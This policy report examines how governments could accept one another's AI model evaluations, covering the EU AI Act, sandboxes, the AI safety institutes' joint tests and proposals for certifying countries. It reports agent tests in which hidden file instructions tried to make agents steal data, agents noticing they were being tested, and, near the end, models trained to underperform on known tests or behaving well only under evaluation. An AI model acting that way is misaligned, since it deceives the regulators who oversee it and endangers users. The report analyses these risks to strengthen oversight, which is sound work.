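Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows foreign testing bodies to assess high-risk AI systems for the European market if their country has a suitable agreement with the EU. These bodies must meet the Act's requirements for testing bodies or an equivalent standard. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could approve a Korean product for sale in Germany, but it would have to judge the product by EU rules rather than Korean ones.

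This would do little for the invented company, because general-purpose models don't need a certificate from a testing body and developers of most high-risk systems may assess themselves. The EU has older agreements of this kind with Australia, Canada and Japan for products such as electrical equipment, but none appears to cover the AI Act.

### Sandboxes and management certificates

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, a former British chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials. Under the AI Act, every member state must set up a sandbox or share one, and taking part has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

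A company that tests a recruitment tool in Spain's sandbox receives a report that authorities in other EU countries must take into account favourably, which should speed up any later checks. But the report does not create a presumption that the tool complies with the Act, whereas following an official EU technical standard would. Ahern thinks this weakness, along with worries about confidentiality, may put companies off using the sandboxes. Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose among national sandboxes that interpret the Act differently, and wants the European Commission to coordinate the sandboxes.

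Companies can already get one kind of AI certificate that is meant to be recognised across borders without a treaty between governments. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certification firm audits the company, a national accreditation body checks the certification firm, and accreditation bodies check one another through an international network.

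The certificate covers a company's procedures, not its models, so a company could have a well-documented process for testing models for weapons risks and still release a dangerous one. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in an older information security standard and argues that AI standards must also address how a model behaves. It proposes a machine-readable label for each AI system, with standard figures for bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Buyers could use the labels to compare products, but a regulator could not use those figures to determine whether a model could help someone make a virus.

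### What happened when three institutes tested one model

The best evidence on whether governments could rely on each other's tests comes from a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the EU. The network, which does not approve models, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus as the science of evaluation.

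The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used familiar public tests to compare their methods, not to find out whether the model was dangerous.

| Test | US | UK | Singapore | Cause of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
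| School maths problems (% correct) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | How software read the answers, and limits on their length |
| Questions about a text, some of them unanswerable (accuracy score out of 100) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 | How the institutes instructed the model |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and transcripts, found the technical causes and reduced the largest gap to 1.6 points.

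The gap on the reading test came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a mistake that debugging could fix. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The teams were measuring different things, so the American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user might get.

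Such differences matter more in tests for dangerous skills, where a low score favors the developer. An institute that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities will make it look safer than it is. Suppose governments agreed to block any model that scored above 80 on a test of weapons knowledge. If the institutes' scores differed as they did on the reading test, the model would fail in Washington but pass in London and Singapore.

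### Testing agents in nine languages

The network's second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined models' safeguards in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%.

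The institutes mostly divided this work by language and topic, so it provides less evidence than the pilot of how much their results would differ. But it exposed other reasons not to rely on a single result. Two other AI models graded the agents and disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language. The disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some agents remarked that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in real use.

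In separate hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes had two open models attempt each task ten times. On 39 of the 79 tasks in one set, even the more consistent model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A regulator that tried each of those 39 tasks once could have got either result. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect in these tests, so a common protocol may not need to fix every detail.

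*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money alone does not explain the pattern, and both countries may have chosen their roles. But an institute that never runs tests would struggle to check results it had agreed to accept. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

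### Why drug regulators had a head start

The main international guideline on good clinical practice dates from 1996, 12 years before the FDA made good clinical practice its condition for accepting foreign trials. With the guideline, inspectors in different countries could ask the same questions about consent, records and side effects.

AI evaluators have nothing as complete. The nearest equivalent is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first joint guidance. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, check automatic graders against human judgement and record changes to their methods. But it covers only automated tests and leaves out how to interpret results. It also excludes most tests of agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. Regulators would need most of these to rely on a foreign finding about weapons.

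The guidance also lets evaluators decide how far to adapt their instructions to a model, depending on their purpose, so the American and British teams in the pilot could both have followed it and still got different scores. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Models also change after testing. A heart drug tested in Belgium is chemically the same when it is sold in Poland, but a developer can alter a model overnight. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that businesses often build on another company's model, which that company may update without telling them. An assessment from January might describe a version that is no longer in use by March.

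The evidence is often secret, too. A detailed account of a test of a model's weapons knowledge could teach someone how to get dangerous answers from the model, and developers could train their models on published test questions. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust their results, but accepts that they should withhold the most sensitive details, such as test data on weapons or hacking. A foreign regulator would need confidential access to that material to judge the work properly.

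### What Britain and the United States could share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers how much the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the network. Thurnherr asks whether the information contains companies' secrets, and whether a leak could strengthen a rival or help a criminal.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network for now |
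|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and risk management | Test results, once the model is released | Test results before release |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The two institutes depended on developers' cooperation, and a company that feared leaks might stop giving them access. Thurnherr suggests the institutes could still share some sensitive material with individual trusted allies.

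This caution would make it hard for other countries to rely on an assessment before release. If South Korea accepted an American approval on these terms, its officials would know the conclusion but could not examine the evidence until Koreans were already using the model. Thurnherr calls the proposal provisional and notes that keeping companies' goodwill would matter less if the institutes could compel them to provide information. The EU's AI Office, which is also in the network, gained that power in August 2026.

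### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. It would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify countries that met them. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A government that wanted its companies to trade would therefore have a reason to regulate them.

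Trager and colleagues drew on international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Aviation shows how one country can press another to meet international standards. In 2021 the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator fell short of those standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the US authority restored Mexico's rating in 2023. The US authority assessed the regulator instead of inspecting every Mexican aircraft, much as the FDA assessed each European inspectorate before relying on its factory inspections.

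The weak point for the invented company would be the Gulf data centre. If the host state had no certificate, the EU and South Korea could refuse the finished model, even though the company is based in California. The company would then have a reason to train elsewhere or to press the host state for better laws.

The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell which model a manufacturer used to design a car, and anyone can download an open model from abroad. A country hit by a ban might also challenge it under world trade law. Even a deserved certificate would show only that a country had a working regulator, not that a particular model was safe. The organisation probably would not refuse to certify the United States or China, and if it did, other countries probably would not stop trading with them.

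No such organisation exists, and few countries seem ready for one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for controlling how AI is deployed. An organisation that began certifying countries now would have to reject most of them or set a low standard. The export controls are the only part of the proposal with a close counterpart today, the American chip rule of November 2026.

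### Recognition for the invented project, step by step

Suppose the United States, Britain, the EU and South Korea wanted to accept one another's tests of the invented model. They could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on which dangers to test for, beginning with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
2. They write a protocol that sets the minimum effort to draw out a model's abilities, the number of attempts at each task and the method of grading.
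3. Each institute tests the same open model. Any institute whose scores fall outside an agreed margin must correct its methods before the others rely on it.
4. The group assigns an assessor, say the British institute. The company gives it the model and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
5. The British institute sends its results and confidential methods to the other regulators, which can repeat a sample of the tests.
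6. Each regulator makes its own decision about release.
7. The company reports later changes, and major ones lead to new tests.

Britain would have to strengthen its institute first, because the institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. The American, Korean and EU authorities could make up for this by requiring the developer to cooperate with whichever assessor the group assigned.

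*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of policy and finds strong benefits from international cooperation on model evaluations and incident monitoring. Incident reports would be the easiest for countries to recognise, because accepting one does not commit a regulator to any judgement about the model. A company could send a single form to the regulator with the shortest deadline, and the others would accept a copy. Some laws would need to change. California's, for instance, lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign regulators.

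Countries could next accept each other's results from automated tests, then from tests of agents and weapons knowledge once the institutes have a protocol for them. They should accept each other's release decisions last, because those depend on more than test results. The EU and South Korea might trust the same score and still disagree about whether a model's benefits justify the risk.

### Loopholes closed and opened

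A company can currently commission several private tests and publish only the most reassuring one. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. If five evaluators test the model independently, the chance that at least one clears it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Recognition would close this loophole if evaluators had to register each test before running it and regulators saw every result. After the pilot, the three institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

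But a company could seek out the most lenient recognised assessor. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, a 2023 proposal, lists races to the bottom among the problems facing AI evaluation. Leniency would be hard to detect, because an institute that searched thoroughly and found nothing could report the same low score as one that barely tried. It would help to assign assessors instead of letting companies choose them, and to act on the more worrying score when two institutes disagree.

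If countries relied on one set of tests, developers could also train a model to do badly on those tests without removing the dangerous ability, or the model might recognise a test and behave well. Thurnherr warns that too little duplication could create a research "monoculture". Each institute should therefore have some tests of its own that it keeps secret from developers.

The hypothetical company could also weaken a filter in one region after approval. The digital fingerprint of the model's weights would not reveal the change if the filter is separate from the weights. The assessment would therefore have to cover the filters and tools that the company sells with the model.
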